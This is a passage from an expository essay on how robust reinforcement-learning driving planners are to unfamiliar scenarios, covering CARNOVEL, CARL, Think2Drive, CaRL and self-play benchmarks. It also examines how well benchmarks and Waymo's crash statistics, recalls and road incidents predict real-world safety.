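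More accurate perception would not have solved the problem. One competing method received the simulator's exact record of the scene instead of camera images. It did as well as the best ensemble in the busy town, at 65%, but completed only 3% of the unusual turns and none of the roundabouts. It could handle heavier traffic on familiar kinds of road, but not unfamiliar road shapes. Filos and colleagues also restricted their planner to 64 typical paths from the training data. This did no harm in familiar scenes but made the planner noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones, presumably because none of the stored paths fitted.

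CARNOVEL also tests whether a learned driver can detect that it is in danger. The researchers collected 50 crashes for each method and measured its uncertainty four seconds before each crash. Disagreement within the ensemble was a useful warning, but the single network's rating of its own path was not. Four seconds is long enough for a person to react and stop in town. The car travelling at 60 mph on low beams, however, can no longer avoid the object once it is less than 4.1 seconds away, so the same warning would come slightly too late.

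### A car wider than any in training

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) starts from the example of someone driving a rental car for the first time, who goes slowly and takes wide turns until the car feels familiar. In the paper's method, CARL (unrelated to CaRL, the 2025 planner by Jaeger and colleagues), the agent practices in varied environments where accidents don't matter, then moves to a new one where an accident ends the run.

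In the driving task, a car has to turn right at a corner without touching the edge of the road. During practice, the car's width varies from 0.1 to 0.05 in the simulator's units. In the test, it can be up to 0.2, twice the width of the widest car in practice. The agent observes the car's position, speed and steering angle, but not its width.

Five networks learn to predict where the car will go and whether it will touch the edge. The agent considers many sequences of actions, each 25 steps long, and scores a sequence A as

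R(A) − λg(A).

R(A) is the predicted reward, and g(A) is the share of networks that flag each step, summed over all steps. A network flags a step if it puts the probability of touching the edge above a threshold β, normally 0.5. The researchers set λ so high that a single flag subtracts 10,000 points, while the bonus for reaching the goal is 100. The agent therefore looks for the sequence with the fewest flags and uses the reward mainly to choose between sequences that tie.

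Only the cautious agent completed the turn with the widest car, while the others hit the edge in nearly every episode. It drove more slowly and swung out wider, and sometimes it overshot, reversed and then finished the turn. At familiar widths, it earned slightly less reward than a planner that ignored the objections.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that had no separate signal for touching the edge and averaged the worst half of the predicted returns (CVaR at 50%). With the widest car, it crashed about as often as the planners without caution. This may be because touching the edge didn't end the practice runs, so a path that clipped the corner could still have a high predicted return even in the worst half of cases.

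The networks could fail to prevent crashes at either a high or a low threshold β. At 0.75, they flagged actions as dangerous less readily, and the agent did best at familiar widths but hit the edge most often in wide cars. At 0.25, the agent often did not turn at all, and sometimes hit a different edge of the road instead. The networks had learned to flag danger at the corner but not at this edge, which the agent had never encountered in training.

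### Learning from a new scene or surviving it

In both studies, the drivers also learn in the unfamiliar scene. Filos and colleagues' adaptive driver requests a demonstration whenever disagreement in the ensemble exceeds a threshold, then updates its networks. On the hardest CARNOVEL tasks, its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. CARL updates its networks after every step and had ten episodes to adapt to each new car.

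To adapt, a learned driver needs a source of information that doesn't cause harm. In CARNOVEL, that source is an autopilot, which stands in for a human who takes over and can already handle a roundabout. A CARL agent learns from its own driving. It can start learning how the car handles from the first turn of the wheel, but it can't learn about a fallen branch around the bend until the branch comes into view.

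In CARL, the cautious agent already did better in its first episode with the widest car, before it had adapted much, and it collided even less in later episodes. The first episode is the better measure of whether a car would survive its first encounter with a hazard, because the total over ten episodes also includes the effect of learning from crashes.

Caution also has limits when an agent first encounters unfamiliar conditions. In another of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart after training with poles 0.4 to 0.8 units long. With poles of 1.5 units or more, nearly every method dropped the pole in every episode, and CARL only delayed the fall.

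### Why CARLA's corner cases were so hard

CARNOVEL's roundabouts are unfamiliar but contain no staged emergencies. CARLA's second version, released in November 2022, added 39 kinds of difficult scenario to the ten in the first. In one of the new scenarios, roadworks block the car's lane on a two-way road, so the car has to wait for a gap, drive in the oncoming lane and return to its own before the next vehicle arrives.

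A rule-based program with a few hundred lines of code had achieved nearly perfect results on the first version. But according to *Think2Drive* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2024), nobody had reported success on the second version a year after its release.

Official routes grew from about one kilometer to seven to ten kilometers, with around 60 scenarios each. Every infraction multiplied the score by a factor below one. Suppose a driver finishes every route but hits a vehicle in one scenario out of ten, and each collision multiplies its score by 0.6. Its expected score is about 78 on a route with six scenarios and 9 on a route with 60. To score 62 on the longer route, it can hit a vehicle in only one scenario out of 50.

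Training data was also scarce. CARLA supplied 90 training routes. Scenarios always occurred in the same few places on these routes, with long stretches of uneventful driving in between. At ten decisions per second, a ten-second wait at a red light produces 100 nearly identical examples.

The scenarios also call for opposite habits. A driver should keep its distance in case the car ahead brakes suddenly, but it has to move close to other cars to merge into fast traffic. Keeping its distance is easier to learn, so an agent may do only that and never learn to merge.

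### Practicing in a learned model

Think2Drive learns a model of the simulator, called a world model, and trains its driver mostly inside that model. Starting from a recorded moment, the world model predicts the next state, the reward and whether the run ends. The driver acts on the prediction, and this repeats for 15 steps, or 1.5 seconds. The researchers stop there because prediction errors build up quickly. A separate network estimates the total reward after that point.

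They made several changes to deal with the rare scenarios:

- A generator cuts routes into short pieces and places scenarios wherever the road allows.
- Half of the world model's training samples come from the end of an episode, where crashes happen.
- The driver practices simple lanes and turns before it meets any scenarios.
- Midway through training, the researchers erase everything the driver has learned but keep the world model, so that the driver can escape a bad habit such as always hanging back.

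After three days of training on one graphics processor, Think2Drive scored 56.8 on the official routes and completed 98.6% of their length. A driver trained with PPO, without a world model, scored 0.7. That comparison exaggerates the value of the world model, because the PPO driver completed only 1% of the official routes. The gap was smaller on 390 short test routes with one scenario each, where PPO scored 57.5 and Think2Drive scored 83.8.

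Think2Drive completed every run in which the car ahead braked hard, and 98% of those in which a pedestrian crossed from between parked cars. It did worst when it had to use the oncoming lane to get around an accident, succeeding 61% of the time. This scenario mostly tests timing, because the car had to accelerate from a standstill and squeeze back into its own lane, and oncoming cars could leave a gap of less than a second.

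Li, Jia and colleagues made rare events common in Think2Drive's training, with 40 practice routes for each kind of scenario. The test used different routes but the same kinds of scenario. The result is good evidence that an agent can learn to handle a known list of corner cases, but very little evidence about cases missing from the list. Think2Drive also doesn't use its world model to look ahead while it drives. It resembles the Dyna agent in Zhao and colleagues' lava experiments, which practiced in a model but had no significant advantage on unfamiliar maps.

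### A simple reward and thirty times more practice

A year later, Jaeger and colleagues got better results with PPO. Their planner, CaRL, uses the reward based on route completion, which stops the car from earning points by waiting at lights. This reward gives an agent fewer hints about how to drive, and at first it did worse than the older, more detailed one. The outcome reversed when each training update used more examples:

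| Reward | Driving score, 256 examples per update | Driving score, 1,024 examples per update |
|---|---|---|
| Older, detailed reward | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

Larger updates let the researchers run many simulators in parallel. They increased training from 10 million steps to 300 million, and the driving score rose from 31 to 64 on the longest6 v2 benchmark, which has 36 routes of one to two kilometers and seven kinds of scenario.

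On the same benchmark, an imitation learner called PlanT scored 62 and the earlier reinforcement learner Roach scored 22. Jaeger and colleagues rebuilt Think2Drive from its published description, and their copy scored only 7. In the original paper, Think2Drive beat a PPO driver modeled on Roach by a wide margin. A gap this large probably has as much to do with implementation details as with the two methods.

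PDM-Lite, a set of hand-written rules, scored highest, at 73. It has an unfair advantage because it gets information from the simulator about which scenario is coming and how it will unfold. It also drove more slowly than CaRL, averaging 12.5 km/h against 16.4 km/h. One of CaRL's two main failures was missing motorway exits. A driver has to move over well before an exit, so CaRL may have missed them because it lacks foresight, but the scores aren't enough to confirm this.

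CaRL also did well on nuPlan's Val14, a standard set of 1,118 recorded situations. The table gives CaRL's closed-loop scores when the other cars replay their recorded movements and when they react.

| Planner | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed, rule-based | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| CaRL, reinforcement learning | 91.3 | 90.6 |
| Diffusion Planner, imitation | 89.6 | 82.7 |
| PlanTF, imitation | 84.6 | 76.1 |
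| Recorded human drive | 93.5 | 80.3 |

CaRL lost less than a point when traffic was reactive rather than replayed, while Diffusion Planner lost 6.9 and PlanTF 8.5. The recorded human drive lost 13 points because a recording can't respond when other cars do something new. But hand-written rules still scored higher than every learned planner, and the best scores were close to the human drive's score in replayed traffic, so a planner with better foresight could not score much higher on Val14.

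### Learning to drive among copies of oneself

Three hundred million steps is small compared with what newer simulators allow. PufferDrive, written in the fast language C, runs about 9,000 times as many steps per second as nuPlan. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) used PufferDrive to train drivers for 100 billion steps, which took about 20 hours on eight graphics processors. Each step simulates a tenth of a second, so the training covered more than 300 years of driving.

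The drivers learn by self-play. One network controls every car in the scene, so each car practices among copies of itself. GigaFlow, an earlier closed system, trained this way for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometers. In each episode, it also gave each car its own randomly drawn reward weights for things like collisions and comfort, and the network received those weights as input. The same network could therefore drive in many styles, and each car had to cope with all of them. Distelzweig and colleagues say this method produces robust drivers but takes a great deal of computation to train them.

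Before the BehaviorBench benchmark, nobody had compared PufferDrive's drivers with other planners on a standard test. BehaviorBench provides an adapter that lets a driver trained in PufferDrive control the car in nuPlan. It also brings other planners into PufferDrive, where tests run much faster.

BehaviorBench has two sets of 1,000 situations from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Random1k is a random sample, and Interactive1k contains the situations with the highest interaction scores. A situation scores higher if many paths cross the car's own, if cars come within three seconds of a collision, or if the human driver had to brake or steer near others. The score is halved if the car needs neither a turn nor a lane change.

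The other cars can follow nuPlan's standard rules, replay the recordings, imitate human drivers or be self-play drivers. Three more types, aggressive, normal and cautious, come from a single network trained with varied rewards, as in GigaFlow. The base collision penalty is 0.2 for the aggressive type and 3 for the other two. When these three types controlled the tested car, the aggressive one collided most, as intended. The cautious one collided slightly more often than the normal one, probably because its hesitation in dense traffic created dangerous situations.

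### Did self-play drivers learn to drive or to play themselves?

The table shows scores out of 100 on Interactive1k, where a planner scores zero for a run if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. The self-play driver learned with PPO and a simple reward.

| Planner | Among self-play cars | Among rule-based cars | Among aggressive cars | Among cautious cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
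| Self-play | 59.5 | 46.7 | 58.4 | 44.3 |
| PDM-Closed | 29.1 | 24.0 | 34.0 | 16.5 |
| SMART, which imitates humans | 33.3 | 27.7 | 34.9 | 21.5 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play drivers overfit to the behavior of their training partners. Their strongest evidence is that the self-play driver caused about ten times as many collisions among rule-based cars as among copies of itself. It caused almost no collisions among its copies at any stage of training, but its collision rate among rule-based cars didn't steadily improve over 100 billion steps. A more detailed reward widened the gap.

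The scores support a weaker version of this conclusion. The self-play driver lost 12.8 points when rule-based cars replaced its copies, but PDM-Closed and SMART, which had not trained with those copies, also lost 5.1 and 5.6 points. The self-play cars seem to be easier for all drivers to drive among, so overfitting may account for only about seven of the 12.8 points. The self-play driver also scored almost as well among aggressive cars as among its copies.

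All three planners did worst among cautious cars, which tend to get in the way. A low score in this traffic often means that the planner's car never reached its goal, so it does not show that the traffic was more dangerous.

The researchers also built a hybrid. It follows PDM-Closed, which generates 15 possible paths and predicts the traffic for four seconds, assuming that every car keeps its speed and direction. If all 15 paths fail, the self-play network suggests actions, and the hybrid simulates each for one second and takes the best. It scored 48.5 among rule-based cars and 64.0 among aggressive ones, both higher than any planner in the table.

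### Routine scenes and hard ones

BehaviorBench's results let readers compare planners on easy and hard sets. InterPlan, which also runs in nuPlan, has 80 situations that its designers made difficult by hand. The surrounding cars are rule-based in all four columns.

| Planner | Val14 (routine) | interPlan (hard) | Random1k (routine) | Interactive1k (hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 92.1 | 41.7 | 63.7 | 24.0 |
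| Self-play | 67.2 | 42.1 | 58.8 | 46.7 |
| Hybrid | 92.5 | 43.2 | 65.8 | 48.5 |
| Diffusion Planner | 82.8 | 25.8 | – | – |

PDM-Closed scores 92 on Val14, 25 points more than the self-play driver, but the two are level on interPlan, where a single situation is worth 1.25 points. On Interactive1k, the self-play driver scores nearly twice as much as PDM-Closed. PDM-Closed can't change lanes, which rarely matters on an ordinary road but matters a lot when something blocks the lane. Its Val14 score therefore mainly reflects how common simple traffic is in that test.

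CaRL, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, scored 90.6 on Val14, so the self-play driver's low score there is not typical of the method. CaRL trained in nuPlan with a reward designed to match the benchmark's score. The self-play driver had no reward for comfort or for keeping a safe distance, and it lost many of its points on those two measures. Distelzweig and colleagues' comparison on the hard sets doesn't include CaRL, so it is unknown whether CaRL would hold up better there than PDM-Closed.

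A high score on Interactive1k doesn't show that a planner can anticipate hidden hazards. The set selects crowded scenes, where the difficulty is negotiating with visible cars. It excludes any scene with fewer than three other road users, so it can't include an empty, unlit road with something lying in the lane. The planners also look only a short way ahead. PDM-Closed simulates four seconds, Think2Drive practiced in stretches of 1.5 seconds, and the hybrid tests its learned actions for one second. The driver on low beams has to slow down more than four seconds before reaching an object that isn't visible yet.

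### Planning for something that may not be there

Contingency planning is a method for exactly this kind of delayed hazard. The planner lists several things that might be true, such as "a pedestrian is about to step out from behind that van" and "nobody is there". It then looks for a plan with a shared beginning and a separate continuation for each case:

choose a to maximize p₁R₁(a, b₁) + p₂R₂(a, b₂) + …

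Here, a is the shared beginning, pᵢ is the probability of case i, bᵢ is the best continuation in that case, and Rᵢ is the resulting return. The shared beginning has to last until the car can detect which case it is in. A planner that assumes the case will be clear immediately has no reason to slow down, because in its calculation the car always brakes in time.

Suppose that a car is traveling at 15 meters per second (54 km/h), brakes at 6 m/s² without delay, and can see behind the van only when it is 12 meters from the pedestrian's path. It needs 18.75 meters to stop. There are three ways to plan:

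- A planner that considers only the most likely case keeps its speed. If a pedestrian does step out, the car hits them at 9 meters per second.
- A planner that treats the pedestrian as certain stops before the van, and may stay there.
- A contingency planner slows to 12 meters per second, the highest speed from which the car can stop in 12 meters. If nobody is there, it speeds up again.

If the agent brakes and accelerates gently, the contingency plan delays it by about half a second. The delay is small because the agent can switch plans once its view opens up. By comparison, the most pessimistic driver in CARNOVEL has to find one path that scores acceptably under all its networks.

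Contingency planning does not solve two earlier problems. When pedestrians rarely step out, slowing down is worthwhile only if the penalty for a collision is large enough. The planner also prepares only for cases on its list. That list could include a known danger such as pedestrians behind vans, but the planner would have no branch for a hazard that its designers had not foreseen and it had not learned about in training.

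Most of the tests described here could not show whether a driver plans this way. Distelzweig and colleagues note that nuPlan, PufferDrive and BehaviorBench all assume that the planner can observe everything around it. CARLA can hide objects from a car's cameras, but CaRL and Think2Drive received information about their surroundings directly from the simulator. A driver that Li, Jia and colleagues trained to imitate Think2Drive from raw sensor data scored 36 on the short routes, less than half of Think2Drive's score.

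A suitable test would need a simulator that hides the pedestrian and a driver that has to rely on its sensors. Researchers could then record the car's speed when the view opens. In the example, any speed above 12 meters per second is unsafe even if nobody is behind the van, so every run would provide evidence, and researchers wouldn't need thousands of runs to see a rare collision.

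## How far do benchmark scores predict safety on real roads?

A car's crash rate on the road depends on how often it meets each kind of hazard and how well it copes:

crashes per mile = f₁p₁ + f₂p₂ + f₃p₃ + …

Here fᵢ is the number of times per mile that the car meets hazard i, and pᵢ is the chance that it then crashes. A benchmark can estimate some of the pᵢ, but it usually gives little information about the fᵢ, and it leaves out every hazard its designers didn't think of.

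This can reverse a ranking. In this invented example, a benchmark tests two drivers on 100 sudden cut-ins and 100 flooded roads, while real traffic has 1,000 cut-ins for every flood.

| Driver | Crashes per cut-in | Crashes per flood | Benchmark crashes | Road crashes per 1,000 cut-ins and one flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1% | 20% | 21 | 10.2 |
| Y | 3% | 2% | 5 | 30.0 |

Y looks four times as safe on the benchmark but crashes three times as often on the road. If the benchmark reported cut-ins and floods separately, a reader who knew how often each occurs on real roads could correct the total.

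### What has to match

Even with the right rates, the pᵢ measured in the test must hold on the road. That requires realistic sensing, vehicle dynamics and reactions from other road users, and a tested policy close to the deployed car's.

| What has to match | Grid worlds | Driving simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards and their rates | The designer chooses both | Recorded traffic gives realistic rates for common events, but hand-built scenarios don't |
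| Sensing and dynamics | The agent usually gets exact cell codes and moves in whole cells | CARLA simulates cameras and steering, but CaRL and Think2Drive got their surroundings directly from the simulator |
| Other road users | Often none, or a few simple rules | Replayed, rule-based or learned cars, and a planner's score depends on which |
| The policy | A small program trained for that grid | A research planner without a taxi fleet's maps, remote staff or limits on where it may drive |

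Grids fail in all four rows of the table, so a crash rate on a grid does not predict one on a road. Simulators do better in the middle two rows, but the first and last remain serious problems.

### How many miles would settle it?

The obvious alternative to a benchmark is to count crashes on real roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive for this to work. They used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for comparison.

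Kalra and Paddock first considered a fleet that never fails. By the rule of three, with miles in place of episodes, it would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. Real fleets do fail, so Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to estimate the death rate to within 20%, and how many to have an 80% chance of showing that it is lower than the human rate when it really is 20% lower.

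| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show at most the human rate, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years for the first figure in the deaths column, 400 for the second and 500 for the third. The formula behind the last row is

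n = λ × (2.49 / (H − λ))²,

where n is the number of miles, H is the human rate, λ is the fleet's true rate, and 2.49 reflects the chosen confidence and chance of detection. Because the difference H − λ is squared, small improvements are extremely expensive to prove. If the fleet were only 5% better than people, it would need 215 billion miles.

Recorded traffic can't be used to estimate how often rare hazards occur, because it covers too few miles. At 25 mph, nuPlan's 1,300 hours of driving cover about 32,500 miles. At the same crash rates, an average driver would have 0.06 reported crashes in that distance.

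Kalra and Paddock assumed that every mile carries the same risk, independent of other miles, and that the human rate is known and fixed. They considered this optimistic because the American traffic death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and more driving is needed when the human rate is uncertain.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. For example, if a fleet's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, the formula above would require only 177 million miles, but even a fleet with no deaths has to drive 275 million. An exact calculation, which allows up to two deaths, gives about 580 million.

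RAND mainly concluded that developers can't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. That still holds, but fleets are now large enough to collect much of the evidence afterwards. Waymo's November 2026 recalls appear to cover its whole driverless fleet of 4,488 cars, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). At RAND's pace of 25 mph around the clock, which no taxi sustains, that many cars would cover 275 million miles in under four months but would need more than 11 years to reach 11 billion.

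### What 271 million driverless miles show

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its own researchers compare the cars' crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas.

The table gives crashed vehicles per million miles. The last column, calculated from Waymo's counts, treats the human rate as exact and allows only for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes.

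| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The top row has the widest interval because it is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. Chance could have considerably affected the size of this reduction, but it is very unlikely to explain all of it.

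The human figures come from police reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury rate upward, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

The reductions differ by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections over the same distance, and Waymo had 15. For front-to-rear crashes, the numbers were 169 and 88, a reduction of only 48%. These crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those expected from human drivers. The totals include crashes regardless of fault, so they don't show how often the Waymo was the car in front, or whether it had braked for a good reason.

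Deaths are too rare for a separate comparison. At RAND's national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271.3 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's rate is lower. Waymo therefore also cites a simulation of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

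Such replays test a car on the mistakes by human drivers that kill people, including speeding and drunk driving, which the software is designed to avoid. They can't reveal a mistake that only the software would make.

### Is the comparison fair?

Waymo did this analysis itself, which is a reason for caution, but outsiders can repeat much of it. The crash reports are public because federal rules require them, and Waymo publishes its mileage and the list of crashes in each category. Its methods have also been through peer review, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles. The Los Angeles Times, in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), reports from its own analysis of federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The number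 of Waymo crashes in Los Angeles nevertheless tripled in a year, as the company put more cars on the road.

One objection is that the human average includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to know how its cars change safety on today's roads, and that nobody has good mileage figures for sober drivers alone. It also cites insurance research that Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, covering 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021. The age of human-driven cars therefore explains little of the gap, though the effect of alcohol remains unknown.

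Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, human drivers' injury rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%.

A more serious limitation is that the comparison leaves out some of the harm an overcautious car can do by stopping where it shouldn't. It includes a crash in which someone hits a stalled Waymo, but not one in which a driver swerves around the Waymo and hits someone else. Waymo explains that police data don't count vehicles that nobody touched, so including such crashes only for Waymo would be unfair.

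The results also apply only to the conditions in which the cars drove. The data include almost no driving in snow, and Waymo excludes freeways because it has too few miles there. The results reflect the performance of the whole service, including remote staff who give the cars guidance on request, rather than the driving policy alone.

Finally, Waymo combines the miles driven with all its software versions. It says splitting them by version would leave too little data for each one. But a long record with old software is only indirect evidence about the next release, and in 2025 one release introduced a fault that earlier ones hadn't shown.

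### The bus that the car was trying not to block

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped but set off again too early. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, Waymo explains that stopping for the bus conflicted with another aim, which was to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. While a car waited, its software could classify it as blocking the bus and drive it on to clear the road.

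The feature was older, but the behavior appeared only after a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars in November.

The cars had generally detected the bus and responded to it, but a change in prediction led them to give the wrong rule priority. They would have received a perfect score on a benchmark that counted only collisions.

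### The car that saw the water

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed and kept going. WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water in the city on April 4.

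The car had detected the danger, though it may have misjudged the water's depth, so this was closer to a failure of foresight than of perception. Slowing down helps when the danger is a collision, because a slower car has more time to stop and does less damage. But even a slow car can float away in deep water, so the last safe decision was to stop at the edge.

The cautious agents in Mohammedalamen and colleagues' driving grid also slowed down when uncertain, and the researchers counted that as success, but slowing down can fail in a flood.

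Waymo recalled 3,791 cars and, as a first remedy, stopped sending them to faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This protects a car before it can detect the water, but somebody has to predict where the floods will be. CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

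### When everyone asks for help at once

A power cut on December 20, 2025 knocked out many of San Francisco's traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for an answer. The same statement, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025), says that Waymo had introduced the checks out of caution.

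In this case, the cars' caution caused the harm. Autonomous cars generally stop when they are unsure, and Philip Koopman, an expert on their safety at Carnegie Mellon University, found the scale of the disruption concerning (Fortune, 2025).

Such a system can fail quickly. Suppose, as an invented example, that remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If cars send 30 requests a minute, they hardly wait. If they send 50, the queue grows by ten every minute, so after an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front.

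In Mohammedalamen and colleagues' digit task, asking for help was worth the same however many pictures were unfamiliar. On the road, help becomes less valuable when every car needs it at once, which is what happens in an unusual event. CARLA and nuPlan would penalize a car that stood still for too long, but they test one car at a time, so neither could show that a help system works for ten cars and fails for a thousand. *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (Bloomberg, 2025) reports that Waymo planned to improve how its software handles power cuts.

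Stanford's Center for Internet and Society published a commentary on the episode arguing that Waymo should be much more forthcoming about such incidents.

### Closed lanes, and a fix that didn't hold

Roadworks are a familiar hazard that can appear in new places, and on freeways they have been harder for Waymo than any of these events. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both.

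Waymo restricted freeway driving and made changes, but the problem returned. Rivers reports eight incidents with closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its cars an "imminent hazard". The department said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective measures, according to CBS News. Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt and no car had collided. It also suspended freeway service in other states. By November 30, it had recalled its cars for this fault and for failing to stay stopped when police officers signaled by hand. The second fault had no remedy yet.

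The low injury rate is consistent with the DMV's ban. The injury figures cover surface streets, and the DMV acted on the danger to road workers on the freeways before anyone was hurt.

The incidents also cast doubt on the assumption in RAND's calculation that crashes are independent. Seven cars made similar mistakes on one day because they ran the same software, which is statistically closer to one failure than to seven independent ones. If crashes cluster in the same way, the usual confidence interval understates the uncertainty about a fleet's crash rate.

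Running the same software in every car also has an advantage. *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so a hazard that appears on one trip in 10,000 turns up about 50 times a week. Most human drivers would rarely see it. The company can study every case and update every car, although the freeway incidents show that an update may still fail.

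### Checking a simulator against the road

The most direct way to check whether simulator scores predict road safety is to test several versions of a driver in both settings and correlate the results, but crashes are too rare for this to be practical. Even a rough estimate of one version's injury-crash rate requires about 30 such crashes, or about 45 million miles of driving at Waymo's current injury-crash rate. All of Waymo's driving up to June 2026 would therefore cover only six versions. With six points, even a strong correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% interval from about zero to 0.98. A similar estimate for serious-injury crashes would require about 2.7 billion miles for a single version.

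Researchers can compare more frequent events instead, such as hard braking or small gaps between cars. This needs far less driving, but it works only if those events predict crashes. In the school bus incidents, a car might have broken the law even while braking gently and keeping its distance.

Feng and colleagues' experiments were closer to real driving than a pure simulation, because a real car drove on test tracks among simulated vehicles. The car's brakes and tires were real, but the results can't confirm that human drivers would have reacted as the simulated ones did.

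Agreement between two simulated tests is easier to check than agreement with real roads, and even that is poor. PDM-Closed and the self-play driver rank in the opposite order in BehaviorBench's interactive situations from nuPlan's routine ones, so at least one of those rankings must be a bad guide to safety on any given road.

Developers can test far more versions of their software in simulation than on the road. Waymo says that it evaluates every new version with several methods before release. It also compares the software's ability to avoid collisions with that of a simulated driver who is unimpaired and watching the danger. This is a more demanding standard than the average human driver, and a simulator can apply it because it can put the software and the simulated driver in the same emergency. After release, the software's record on the road serves as a check on the whole process.

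Outsiders can't easily tell how much any of this has to do with reinforcement learning. Waymo describes features, priorities and predictions of what others will do in its recall filings, but not which parts it trained or whether it used rewards, human examples or hand-written rules. The PPO agents tested in CARLA may therefore be quite different from the software that drives the taxis.

### What is a toy environment worth?

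Defenders of simple environments could argue that a small board can reproduce each of these incidents. The flood would need a strip of water whose depth the agent can't see, a detour, and a large penalty for entering deep water. The school bus would need one rule against blocking the bus and another against passing it. The power cut would need many agents sharing a few helpers. Researchers could run thousands of episodes on each board in minutes and compute the right decision exactly. If an agent drove slowly into the water, they would have found a specific, repeatable flaw without damaging any cars.

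A skeptic could object that all three boards rely on hindsight. The school bus fault arose because an old feature interacted with a new prediction method, and a designer who had foreseen it could have fixed it. Passing the tests wouldn't show how often a car fails on the road, because the boards include neither the true hazard rates nor the deployed driving system. Failing them might not matter much either, since a fleet has other protections. For example, Waymo first responded to the floods by keeping its cars away from them.

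Failure rates on a grid don't predict failure rates on real roads, but a failure on a grid can still be informative if its cause would also be present in a car. For example, averaging the predictions of several networks can hide the few that predict danger just as easily when the networks process camera images. By contrast, the erratic behavior in the shifted lava grid probably came from numerical cell codes, which a car with cameras doesn't receive. That failure would have to be reproduced with realistic input before it counted as evidence against a driving system.
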